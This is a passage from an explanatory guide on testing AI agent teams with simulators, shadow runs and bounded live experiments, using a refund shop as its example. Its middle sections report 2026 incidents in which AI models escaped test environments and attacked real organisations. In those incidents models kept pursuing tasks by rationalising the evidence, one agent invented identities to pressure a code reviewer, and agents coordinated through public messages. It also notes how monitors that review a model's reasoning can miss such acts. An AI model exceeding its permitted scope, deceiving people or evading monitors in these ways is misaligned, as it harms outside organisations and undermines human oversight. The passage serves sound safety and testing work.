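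The persistence of twenty people may therefore have mattered more than the live services. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one found a way. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of vulnerabilities and didn't estimate how often each failure occurs. The refund shop's engineers could invite similar testers to attack the copied shop.

### Simulators that weren't isolated

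A simulator protects outsiders only if the agents in it can't reach them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact hadn't noticed the access.

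In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. It was told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

| Model | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|
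| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and it reached a database of live records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that 15 real systems installed |
| Internal research model | It broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

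Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. But it later found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to risk harm in order to finish the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model's behaviour didn't change meaningfully, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Engineers therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that it has left the simulator and stop.

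The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of cybersecurity exercises with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (about 21%), and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Agents tested together can therefore form communication links that the test's designers didn't create.

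The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't discover it until 28 July. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The conditions in these tests differ greatly from those at a refund desk. The models had instructions to carry out cyberattacks and ran without some of their usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But fault injection can recreate two of the conditions, because a malicious test agent also has instructions to do harm and a fault can make a task impossible. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models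 more likely to break rules, although some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed.

A refund team whose order database rejects every request is in a similar position. Its engineers should give it a permitted way to finish, such as referring the customer to a person.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new rules for cybersecurity tests run by Anthropic and its partners. By default, the test environment has no internet access and can connect only to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the environment. Testers check the configuration before every evaluation and confirm that the task has a solution. AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and checks that tasks are solvable.

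Anthropic also tells testers to phrase limits as instructions instead of descriptions. The statement "You do not have internet access" may be wrong, and an agent that finds a connection may conclude that it is part of the simulation. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network is misconfigured. In its first report on the incidents, Anthropic judged that Claude would probably not have used the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

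Both organisations have added or are adding monitors that watch a run as it happens. Anthropic's monitor can block an action before it takes effect, end the run and alert a person. Another type of monitor reviews a model's reasoning after the run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. In the refund shop, the decision to stop a run should therefore depend on what agents do, such as contacting an unknown address, and not on how they explain it.

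Better isolation makes a simulator safer but no more realistic. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems. A live test might show whether the results hold there, but it could expose real companies to attack.

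### Between the simulator and the live shop

A shadow run gives a second team of agents the same inputs as the live team but no power to act. When a customer writes about a broken grinder, the live team pays the refund, while the shadow team's payment request goes to a replica that only records it. Engineers can remove the clause about the earlier $60 from the shadow team's report and see whether that team would have paid $140. At 2,000 refunds a day and $0.20 a run, shadowing one refund in ten costs $40 a day.

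Shadow runs become less realistic as soon as the shadow team and the live team behave differently. If only the shadow team asks whether the customer has already received any money, the real customer never sees the question, so a simulated customer has to answer. Agreement between the teams doesn't prove that either is right, because both may make the same mistake. When the shadow team reads data, it must not change anything, for example by marking a support ticket as handled. Engineers should replace private details before adding a malicious agent, since it could misuse real ones even if it couldn't make payments.

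A small live experiment can then test something that the shadow run can't show, such as how real customers respond to a delay. Suppose the engineers delay the worker's report by ten seconds in 1% of refunds, or 20 a day. The most they can lose is

greatest loss = refunds affected before the stop × greatest loss per refund

If staff check the payments once a day and no refund can exceed $140, the limit is 20 × $140 = $2,800. A program that compares each sum with the order database could stop the experiment before the shop pays the first wrong sum. The spending limit should be part of the payment service, where the agents can't change it. The engineers also need a plan for refunds that are in progress when the experiment stops, such as handing them to staff.

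Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 faulted refunds, which the engineers would need ten days to collect at 20 a day. Live experiments of this size are therefore better for checking a specific prediction from the simulator than for searching through dozens of faults.

Whichever method they use, the engineers should give test agents only credentials that are worthless outside the test. These might include a payment account that can't move money and email addresses that belong to the shop. An agent then gains nothing by leaking its credentials or escaping with them. The engineers still need to isolate the agents, because an agent may obtain other credentials. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model entered a security company's systems with credentials it had obtained from outside the exercise.

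### Choosing where to run a test

A live experiment makes sense only if engineers can undo the worst plausible result, nobody outside the shop would face more than an ordinary inconvenience, and there is a specific doubt about how faithful the simulator is that could change their decision and that the simulator can't settle. If the simulator already shows that a missing clause causes overpayments, the engineers can repair the verifier without testing the fault on customers.

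| Disturbance | Worst plausible result | Where to run it |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's report arrives ten seconds late | A customer waits longer | Simulator, then a few live refunds if a doubt remains |
| The report loses its last clause | The shop pays too much and may not get the money back | Simulator, then shadow runs |
| A payment confirmation goes missing | The shop sends the same transfer twice | Simulator, then the payment provider's test account |
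| A corrupted message leads an agent to delete orders | Other customers' records disappear | Simulator |
| A malicious agent lies to the team | It deceives people or agents outside the shop | Isolated simulator only |

The choice is difficult when a live test could do irreversible harm and the engineers seriously doubt that the digital twin is accurate. Testing on customers would still be unsafe, so the engineers need other evidence. To test a missing payment confirmation, for example, employees could buy goods with the shop's money and request refunds through the real payment service. The money would move between accounts that the shop controls, and the only people at risk would have agreed to take part.
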